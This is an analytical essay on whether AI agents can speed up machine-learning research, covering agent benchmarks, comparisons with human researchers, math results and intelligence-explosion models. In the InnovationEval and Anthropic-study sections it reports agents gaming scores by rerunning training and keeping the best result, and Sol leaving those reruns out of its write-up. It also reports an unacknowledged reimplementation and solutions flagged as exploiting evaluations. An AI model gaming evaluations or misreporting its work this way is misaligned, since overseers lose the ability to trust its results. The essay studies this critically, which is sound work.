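Researchers at AI companies report that small experiments often mislead them. Ho recounts that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose idea A has a gain of 2 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, but the gain shrinks by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. Idea B has a gain of 0.8 at that scale, so it does harm at first, but its gain grows by 30% with every tenfold increase.

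| Training compute | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ FLOPs | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| $10^{21}$ FLOPs | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOPs | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A group that tested only at $10^{18}$ would keep the wrong idea. Tests at $10^{18}$, $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ would show both trends and use about one nine-thousandth of the compute of a single run at $10^{24}$. The group would then have to trust an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, much like the one in the MIT study.

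Some methods barely work in small models. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. With eight attempts per question, a model that answers correctly 0.1% of the time gets at least one right answer on fewer than 1% of questions, while a model that answers correctly 30% of the time does so on 94%. A researcher who tried the method on the weaker model would probably have given up on it.

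Other methods solve problems that small models don't have. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention needs, brought little visible benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mainly on small models. It became important as models grew, as Josephson describes.

Large experiments can also make good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so finding it now would take less research taste than it did in 2017. In the cost model, a larger test raises the cost $c$, but for an innovation like the Transformer it also raises $s$, the chance that researchers recognize a working method when they test it.

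## What AI agents have discovered as researchers

If larger experiments make good ideas easier to recognize, AI agents with enough GPUs might find such ideas by themselves. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 with InnovationEval, in which Owen and Bye asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $7,500 at $2.50 an hour, and no internet access.

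Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers published in January 2026. Neither model's training data included it.

### SDPO, the method to match

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) addresses a weakness in GRPO, which gives each answer a single score. If a long program fails because of one wrong symbol, GRPO makes every symbol in it less likely. But a failed program usually produces information that the score leaves out, such as an error message with a line number.

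SDPO adds this feedback to the prompt and has the same model reread its own answer. Each token $y_t$ then gets its own score:

$$A_t = \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid \text{question, feedback, earlier tokens})}{\pi(y_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})}.$$

In one example, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)" and receives feedback that n should not be included. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after. The score is $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$, so training makes "+ 1" much less likely. If the word "return" has a probability of 0.95 both times, its score is zero and training does not push its probability up or down.

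Rereading takes little extra compute because the model doesn't have to write a new answer. It also lets the model learn from questions it got wrong on every attempt, which GRPO cannot do. On a set of programming-contest problems, a model with 8 billion weights reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO.

SDPO is a fairly typical human innovation. Researchers already trained models to imitate the probabilities of a stronger "teacher" model. Hübotter and colleagues noticed that a model with feedback has more information than the same model without it, so the model can be its own teacher.

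### What the agents achieved

Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best score. As with ASI-Arch's designs, picking the best of several noisy scores can make a method look better than it is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" in its working notes but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

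Newer models whose training data probably included SDPO also had trouble. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with an unacknowledged partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Geoffrey Hinton's careless first test of dropout had failed in the same way. In the formula $E = c/(ps)$, Fable 5.1's failure was in $s$, the chance of recognizing a working method, so better ideas would not have prevented it.

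InnovationEval sets a high bar because SDPO is a published success. Nobody knows how often a human team with the same budget would match it. In the SDPO paper's science experiments, a run took four GPUs about six hours, so 3,000 GPU-hours would cover about 125 runs of that size. Owen and Bye have tested only one innovation so far, and they say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

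Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis after giving agents two unpublished questions in July 2026. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' work as conference reviewers and rejected both results. Yet the agents had understood the questions and proposed directions much like the researchers' own. They mainly lacked the judgment to tell when they had adequately solved a problem. In both experiments, then, some of the problems arose after the agents had a promising idea.

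### How different agents' methods are from human ones

A high score doesn't show whether an agent invented something or reused a known method. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured the difference directly. They collected 327 human entries for six tasks, such as classifying photographs of birds and forecasting the weather, and divided the methods into modules. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. An invented example with three modules shows how this works:

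| Method | Network | Loss | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human method 1 | Type A | Standard | One network |
| Human method 2 | Type B | Special | Average of several networks |
| Agent's method | Type B | Standard | Average of several networks |

The agent's method differs from human method 1 in two modules and from human method 2 in one, so its distance from the nearest human method is 1.

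Of the agents' real methods, 45.3% were identical to a human method by this measure, and another 28.4% differed from one in a single module. Only 3.2% did not fit the human-derived set of modules at all, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 setups, eight of them on the same task, classifying emotions in text. In all ten, the best method averaged the predictions of several models, a standard way to raise a score.

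The agents rarely looked for ideas elsewhere. They had internet access in 60 setups but searched for existing methods for the task in only two of them.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how human papers would score. Many important innovations would score low. AdamW differs from Adam in one module, and a residual network differs from a highway network mainly in the form of its skip connections. The Transformer, by contrast, would probably have differed from earlier translation networks in several modules. A fair comparison would hide each human method in turn and measure its distance from the methods published before it, but Yang and colleagues report no such figure. The agents also had only one day on an older GPU and aimed to score well, and most human engineers would reuse known methods under those conditions too.

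In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AI judges instead of a distance measure to assess novelty. They had seven models attempt 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model, three times each. The judges reviewed each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all, and rated three as novel and 16 as exploiting the evaluation. Li and colleagues conclude that current agents work more like engineers who optimize than like independent researchers.

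This study also lacks a human baseline. Many of the tasks start with a deliberately inefficient program and include an expert's reference solution. A good engineer would solve most of them with known techniques, and the judges would presumably rate that work as unoriginal too. The study is better evidence about where agents struggle. The agents nearly always produced working code, with execution scores between 0.88 and 0.97 out of 1, but their scores for finding a strong direction early were much lower, between 0.47 and 0.61.

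### Agents against 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared agents with people. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior the method closed. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

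The human comparison group was 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety, who had each written a paper on one of the faults. They spent up to eight hours on their proposals and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and they had only about four ideas per fault, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts per fault. If both groups' ideas were equally good on average and varied equally in quality, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about 1.0. The agents could therefore have won just by testing more ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

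For all ten faults, the agents' leading methods also beat the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen, so their success was not just luck with noisy scores. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on a behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

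Research taste seems to have mattered little. Chen and colleagues started 30 more runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The cost model predicts this result when a test takes half an hour on one GPU, because a poor starting idea wastes little time.

The study also compares the novelty of the agents' methods with that of human ideas, which the other two do not, though only for two faults, sycophancy and power seeking. An AI judge gave the agents' winning methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues had the agents discard any proposal the judge found too familiar, the winning methods' scores rose to 64 and 66, and they did at least as well on the main tests. In the separate behavioral audit, the more novel method did much better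 on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

These scores come from an AI judge and rate proposals written in eight hours, not finished papers. Still, the scores suggest that agents reuse familiar methods partly because nobody asks them for new ones. Without that request, they settled on whatever approach dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same approach from a 2023 paper.

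As in InnovationEval, some agents exploited random variation in scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance.

### Autoresearch, training recipes and the AI Scientist

Andrej Karpathy's public project autoresearch uses the same kind of loop to improve a small language model. An agent edits the training program, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss falls. Owen and Bye count this as evidence that AI can optimize a defined measure, which they distinguish from carrying out a whole research project.

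*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version run at Carnegie Mellon University. Agents specialized in different areas, such as architecture, data or optimization, and all could read a shared record of earlier trials. After the run started, no human chose or repaired anything.

| Task | Trials | Improvements kept | Gain over the starting recipe |
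|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: a model of at most 16 megabytes, trained in ten minutes | 900 | 36 | 0.81% lower loss |
| NanoChat: a small language model | 200 | 5 | 38.7% higher score |
| CIFAR-10: reaching 96% accuracy quickly | 97 | 4 | 4.59% less time |

The size of the gain depended heavily on the starting point. Parameter Golf began from a public record that contestants had already worked hard to improve, and 900 trials lowered the loss by less than 1%. In the NanoChat recipe, some attention layers were using a slow routine that nobody had replaced for the hardware in use. An agent found this and moved all 12 layers to a faster routine. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text, which produced most of the gain.

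The hit rate across the three tasks was 3.8% (45 of 1,197). Ning and colleagues say the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the Transformer was.

In a 200-trial comparison on Parameter Golf, agents with the shared record found 16 improvements and agents without it found three. In Smith's experiment with DNA programs, by contrast, independent attempts beat most versions of a loop that learned from earlier results. Parameter Golf's strict limits may explain why the results differ. Without the record, 61.5% of trials ran over the time allowed for evaluation, compared with 19.0% with it, so much of what the agents learned from one another was probably how close they were to the limit.

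*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a more ambitious system, which generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper about them and has another AI program review it. Its inventors, who include Jeff Clune, tried it on three topics: small language models, diffusion models and "grokking". Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into new data, which in these experiments meant simple sets of two-dimensional points. Grokking is when a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has memorized its training data. In 2025 a later version submitted three papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. This shows that an AI system can produce a presentable paper, but a workshop's standards are much lower than those a method must meet before other researchers adopt it.

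### The contrast with mathematics

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond recombining familiar methods. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no solution satisfies more than a tiny share. This means a fast method for telling them apart would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that researchers believe to be hard. In the blog post *The Mathocalypse* that month, Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture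 for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

These results make it hard to argue that AI systems can only rearrange what people have already done. An expert did not always have to supply the direction, either. For Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which quotes his prompt, cautions that simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

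The usual explanation for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof quickly and with certainty. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which it found with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, is an extreme case. The conjecture says that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test, it's possible to reverse them to recover the inputs from the outputs. To confirm a counterexample, a mathematician only has to verify that the formulas pass the test and that two different inputs give the same output. A new training method has no such check, so researchers have to train models with it. The scores vary from run to run, and success in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

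### Whether cheap checking explains the difference

If easy, certain checking were enough to speed up discovery, discovery should have sped up wherever such checking is available. The table compares the agents' results with the public records that *Q* collected up to August 2026.

| Task | How researchers check a result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws | Run the attack | Sharp acceleration |
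| Open problems in mathematics | Check the proof | Some acceleration by August |
| GPT-2 and CIFAR-10 speed contests | Seconds to minutes of training, repeated because of noise | No clear acceleration |
| Fixing faults in small language models | About 30 minutes of training on one GPU | Agents beat untested human proposals |
| Matching SDPO | Hours of training on several GPUs | At most 15% of the gain |

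The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 between January and early August 2026. Progress in mathematics has sped up a great deal since the summer. In the December 2026 analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

The last two rows of the table also fit the explanation. The Anthropic study's agents made about 150 attempts per fault at half a GPU-hour each, or roughly 75 GPU-hours per fault. That is one-fortieth of what each model had in InnovationEval, but it was enough for at least as many tests. The comparison is imperfect because the goals also differed. The Anthropic study's agents had to improve on an untrained model and on proposals that nobody had refined, whereas Sol and Fable 5 had to match a finished method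 that already beat a strong baseline.

The speed contests are the main evidence against the explanation. Entries take little compute to score, and people have used a lot of compute on the contests, but by August AI systems had set only five of the GPT-2 records, which made up a fairly small share of the progress. In the CIFAR-10 contest, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest. The chess program Stockfish can be tested automatically in thousands of games, yet it has kept improving at about its old rate.

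One possible reason is that a contest has a single record to beat, while mathematics and software contain many separate targets. Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of solving any given problem. Given 1,000 open problems, it would solve about 20, and newspapers would report those as discoveries. Given one problem chosen in advance, it would fail 98% of the time. InnovationEval and the two unpublished questions tested AI systems on problems chosen in advance. A contest record also gets harder to beat the longer people work on it, as the results on Parameter Golf suggest, whereas solving one open problem does not make the next one harder.

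Secrecy and restrictions complicate the comparison further. AI companies have good reason to publish a famous proof but keep a better training method secret, so public records may miss much of the progress in machine learning. Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5 helps with developing leading language models. The examples it gave of restricted work concerned pretraining and hardware, not post-training, but the limits may still have lowered the model's score in InnovationEval.

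Cheap checking may matter most during training, before the search begins. Developers can use a proof checker to reward a model for millions of practice attempts, which should raise the hit rate $p$ and lower the cost $c$ of each later test. Practice at inventing training methods takes far more compute. At 24 GPU-hours per experiment, the size of a run in the SDPO paper, a million practice experiments would cost about $60 million in GPU time. In the GPT-2 speed contest, where a run takes about 80 seconds on eight GPUs, a million runs would cost less than $500,000, so developers could afford to train models on that kind of research much sooner.

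## What the record implies for forecasts

If developers train AI systems to do this research well, those systems could help build better ones, which would do the same in turn. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop accelerates progress without growth in hardware. Whether that can happen depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and on how much compute it takes to test them. The history of earlier techniques gives some evidence on both.

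### Returns to research effort

Most forecasts of the loop rely on a single number, $r$, the returns to research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines $r$ as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Efficiency here means how many AI researchers a company can run on a given set of chips, with a gain in their ability counted as the equivalent gain in their number.

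Suppose AI systems do all the research. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research workforce, but the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

Each doubling takes less time than the last if $r$ is above 1, the same time if $r$ is exactly 1, and more time if $r$ is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

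| $r$ | Second to fifth doublings, in days |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 19, 12, 8, 5 |

Even with $r = 0.7$, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in the first year before progress slowed much further. If $r$ stayed at 3, efficiency would double infinitely many times in 82 days. That is impossible, so $r$ would have to fall as software approached its physical limits.

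Researchers estimate $r$ from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's estimates for several fields: 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They adjust upward for post-training and gains in ability, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4.

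Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out two errors with opposite effects. Estimates for language models assumed that software became 3 times as efficient each year. If the true figure is 10 and the estimate of research effort is unchanged, $r$ roughly doubles. But some of the measured progress came from scale-dependent innovations, whose gains grew because companies used more training compute. That part of the progress would stop on fixed hardware. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

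Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how strong the loop is today, when AI systems do not yet do all the research. They multiply three numbers: the returns to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

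They set the returns to research at 1 and measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They find that the score rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$. The threshold is therefore $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$, so each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, the higher scorer.

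Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the implied productivity gain is about 9% per point ($\ln 4 / 16 \approx 0.09$). That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs, though. If yearly progress is tenfold, as Ho estimates, rather than threefold, the returns to research come to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which the 9% gain per point would exceed. If productivity has doubled rather than quadrupled, the gain per point is only 4%, below either threshold. We can't tell from the available data whether the loop already sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

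### The compute bottleneck

Research needs experiments as well as researchers, and a software intelligence explosion would multiply only the researchers. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. For experiment compute $K$ and labor $L$, research output is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}} + (1 - \gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma - 1}}.$$

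The weight $\gamma$ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and $\sigma = 0.5$, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

$$F = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}.$$

If $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, so does $F$. As $L$ grows without limit, $1/L$ falls to zero and $F$ approaches 2, so adding researchers could at most double the output. The table shows how the gain from added labor depends on $\sigma$ when compute stays fixed.

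| Labor | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula inside a model of software progress:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}.$$

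Here $A$ is the quality of the software, $\theta$ is a constant, $\phi$ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and $\lambda$ allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion requires $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which is the same as $r > 1$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, extra labor soon stops helping, and an explosion requires $\phi > 1$. If $\phi$ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

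To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should shift their spending toward compute when its price falls. When Whitfill and Wu counted compute in FLOPs, they found a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute replace each other easily. When they counted it in experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

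The two estimates disagree because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, as leading models grew faster than compute became cheaper. Throughout, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This looks like substitution toward an input that was getting cheaper if the unit is a FLOP, but if it is a large experiment, companies were buying something that kept getting more expensive, apparently because they couldn't do without it.

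Neither estimate is strong. The data cover 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. Another way of calculating compute prices lowers the high estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

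Whether to use FLOPs or large experiments as the unit depends partly on the history of machine learning. FLOPs are the right unit if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but if they have to test ideas near the frontier, the right unit is the large experiment.

### What AI changes in the cost of a discovery

In the cost formula $E = c/p$, AI can lower the cost $c$ of a test or raise the hit rate $p$. The cost $c$ consists of labor and compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test takes $600 of a researcher's time and $400 of compute, and that one test in ten works.

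| Change | Cost per discovery |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| Agents do the labor for nothing | $4,000 |
| The hit rate doubles | $5,000 |
| Each test needs a tenth of the compute | $6,400 |
| Free labor and smaller tests | $400 |
| All three | $200 |

Making labor free saves more than any other single change here, but that saving comes only once. After that, compute is the whole cost, and further savings have to come from choosing experiments better or running smaller ones. Agents also cost money to run, because they use the same kind of chips as the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

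So far, agents seem to have lowered $c$ more than raised $p$. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes testing product ideas faster and more cheaply but finding good ones about as often as before. That is one person's experience with products rather than research, but it fits the agents' low hit rates in machine learning experiments.

If half of an engineer's time goes to work other than coding, and that work has to grow in step with the code, even instant coding could only double the engineer's output. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Either the other work limits output less than this assumes, or much of the extra code is worth little.

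### If discovery is mostly insight

The argument that automation has to wait for research taste runs as follows:

1. Researchers found most of the landmark techniques because they had a good reason to try them.
2. Future advances of that size will also need good reasons, because blind testing on large models takes too much compute.
3. Current AI systems seldom have that kind of judgment about open problems.
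4. AI will therefore speed up research only modestly until it acquires research taste.
5. It could then speed up research a great deal, because good choices save most of the compute that a search would use.

The claim about landmark techniques holds up fairly well for residual connections, attention, rotary embeddings and the central idea of the Transformer, even allowing for unpublished failures. It does not hold for progress as a whole. In recent years, better training data has improved efficiency more than better architectures have, and much of the work on data looks like search. The argument therefore applies better to rare, large advances than to ordinary year-to-year improvement.

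*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain why one missing skill could hold up the whole research process. In its model, research consists of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of its AI, but only more capable AI reduces the number of tasks that need people. If choosing what to test is one of those tasks, even a million AI programmers would have to wait for a few people to decide what to build.

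InnovationEval supports the claim that AI lacks taste, but AI may be catching up. Anthropic compared the research decisions of its models with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models released in 2025 outperformed the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This was the company's own test, and making a decision within a project is probably easier than finding a problem as fruitful as learning from human feedback. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that taste is a separate faculty that AI will acquire only much later.

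The last step is weaker than it seems, because a hit rate can't exceed 1. If one in five of a company's tests already works, perfect choices would reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of five. At the Carnegie Mellon agents' 3.8% hit rate, the limit is a factor of 26. Those reductions are large but not explosive, and to go further, AI would have to choose more valuable problems or design much smaller tests that still give the right answer. Christiano's choice of problem and the small experiments behind rotary embedding show that people can do both, but they don't show how much better than people an AI could become.

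### If discovery is mostly search

The opposing argument starts from what agents can already do:

1. Much of the progress in machine learning comes from testing many candidates and keeping the best.
2. Present agents can propose, write, run and score tests with little help.
3. AI can therefore speed up research now, without research taste.
4. Every test uses compute, and the supply grows only as fast as companies can obtain chips.
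5. Experiment compute therefore sets the pace, however many agents there are.

Agents have done well at this kind of work, but their returns seem to flatten early. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study of the GPT-2 speed contest, in which human contributors' labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements for less, but after a few thousand dollars per run they hardly improved further, while people kept finding more. The evidence comes from a single agent run on a heavily optimized program, so newer models might well get further.

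Steps that agents can't improve can also limit the gains from search. Suppose a training run has two steps that each take 50 hours, and agents can speed up only one of them. Cutting that step to 5 hours makes the run 1.8 times as fast, and eliminating it would make the run only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check, such as GPU code, and progress then slows until AI can help with the rest.

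Software improvements can loosen the limit that chips put on the number of tests. A company that halves the compute needed for a training run can do twice as many runs on the same chips. Eth and Davidson think this might allow progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. It works as long as researchers can keep testing at the same level of performance. But Whitfill and Wu point out that it doesn't help if researchers always have to test near the frontier, because better algorithms improve the largest models and the experiments in the same proportion.

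The two arguments make different predictions:

| | Mostly insight | Mostly search |
|---|---|---|
| When acceleration starts | Once AI matches good researchers' taste | With present agents |
| What sets the pace | How well AI chooses | The supply of experiment compute |
| How far it goes | Possibly very far on fixed hardware | About as far as more chips and smaller tests allow |
| Early evidence | Agents invent methods that other people adopt | Many small gains, and a growing demand for compute |

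If past innovations came mainly from insight, we should therefore expect a later but possibly sharper acceleration than if they came mainly from search. Limits on compute would also matter more if progress depends on search, although Barnett's catalog suggests that many of the past decade's innovations would have been possible even under strict caps.

### Cheap ideas, expensive proof

The record also suggests a third possibility, in which small groups find ideas cheaply and most of the cost lies in showing which ones work at scale. That changes the formula. Let $c_1$ and $p_1$ be the cost and hit rate of small tests, $c_2$ the cost of a large test, and $p_2$ the share of promising small results that survive it. The expected cost of an innovation that works at scale is

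$$E = \frac{c_1/p_1 + c_2}{p_2}.$$

Suppose a small test costs 1 unit and a large test costs 1,000, one in 20 ideas looks promising in a small test, and one in ten of those survives a large test. Finding one idea that survives then costs $(20 + 1{,}000) \times 10 = 10{,}200$ units. If AI made all the small tests free, it would save only 200 units, or 2%. If AI raised the survival rate to one in two, by recognizing which small results would hold up, the cost would fall to 2,040. Under these assumptions, many new ideas from AI would be of little use to a company that couldn't afford to run large tests on them, and the most valuable kind of research taste would be the ability to predict the results of large tests from small ones.

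Several cases suggest that small experiments can produce ideas, but that proving them takes further testing, often at larger scale. Highway networks worked on small problems before Microsoft showed what very deep networks could do on ImageNet. EleutherAI tested a blogger's rotary embedding on much larger models. Most published changes to the Transformer failed when other researchers retested them, which is the source of the one-in-ten survival rate. Epoch AI also cites RLHF and training for reasoning as ideas that people could have come up with using small models but could prove only with large ones. The mixed results of OpenAI's experiments with GPT-2 are consistent with this pattern.

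Other cases fit badly. FlashAttention and SDPO did not need tests near the frontier, and the Transformer beat the best translation systems of 2017 using a single machine. Showing that an idea worked at the frontier took little compute then because the best systems were small, and it takes a lot now that they have grown. Barnett's compute figures can't settle the matter, because they combine the compute for experiments that led to an idea with the compute for those that confirmed it.

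This third reading therefore describes architectures and optimizers better than it describes GPU software or post-training. It also depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, which Whitfill and Wu include in their model as a multiplier. A company that can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. This is sometimes possible. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its performance from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. If AI became much better at such predictions, compute would be less of a bottleneck, even without new chips.

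### Forecasts built on taste or counted insights

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes research taste in its forecasts. In the model it released in December 2025, coding labor and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines the average value of an experiment. The model multiplies the two to get research effort, so doubling taste helps as much as doubling the number of experiments.

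In such a model, AI programmers soon run into the compute limit, but taste has no comparable limit. The group therefore considers a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste produces better AI, which then has even better taste, all on a fixed supply of compute. This requires the value of an experiment to keep growing long after the hit rate is close to 1. The history of machine learning doesn't show whether that is possible, because every example comes from within the human range of ability. Estimates of how quickly AI's taste will improve are based largely on judgment.

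The Median Group, a small research organization, tried a simpler approach in the late 2010s. It listed the insights that had led to modern AI, with their dates, and assumed that the remaining ones would arrive at about the historical rate. Anyone using the model has to guess what share of the necessary insights has already been found. If the field found half of them in 70 years, the rest would take another 70. If it found 70% in that time, the rest would take 30 years, and if it found 90%, about 8.

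The result depends mostly on that guess, which can't be derived from a list of past discoveries. Past insights are also hard to count. Residual connections could be dated to 1991, 1997 or 2015, and the Transformer could count as one insight or as half a dozen. The insights also vary greatly in importance, since two changes produced nearly nine-tenths of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Assuming a constant rate is especially doubtful if AI starts producing the insights.

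Other forecasts are the judgments of well-informed people. In a METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The questions differ, but such wide disagreement suggests that none of these models has persuaded the people who know the subject best.

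### Measured speed-ups at Anthropic

Companies can now roughly check whether research is speeding up. A METR team worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team studied internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, as summarized by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

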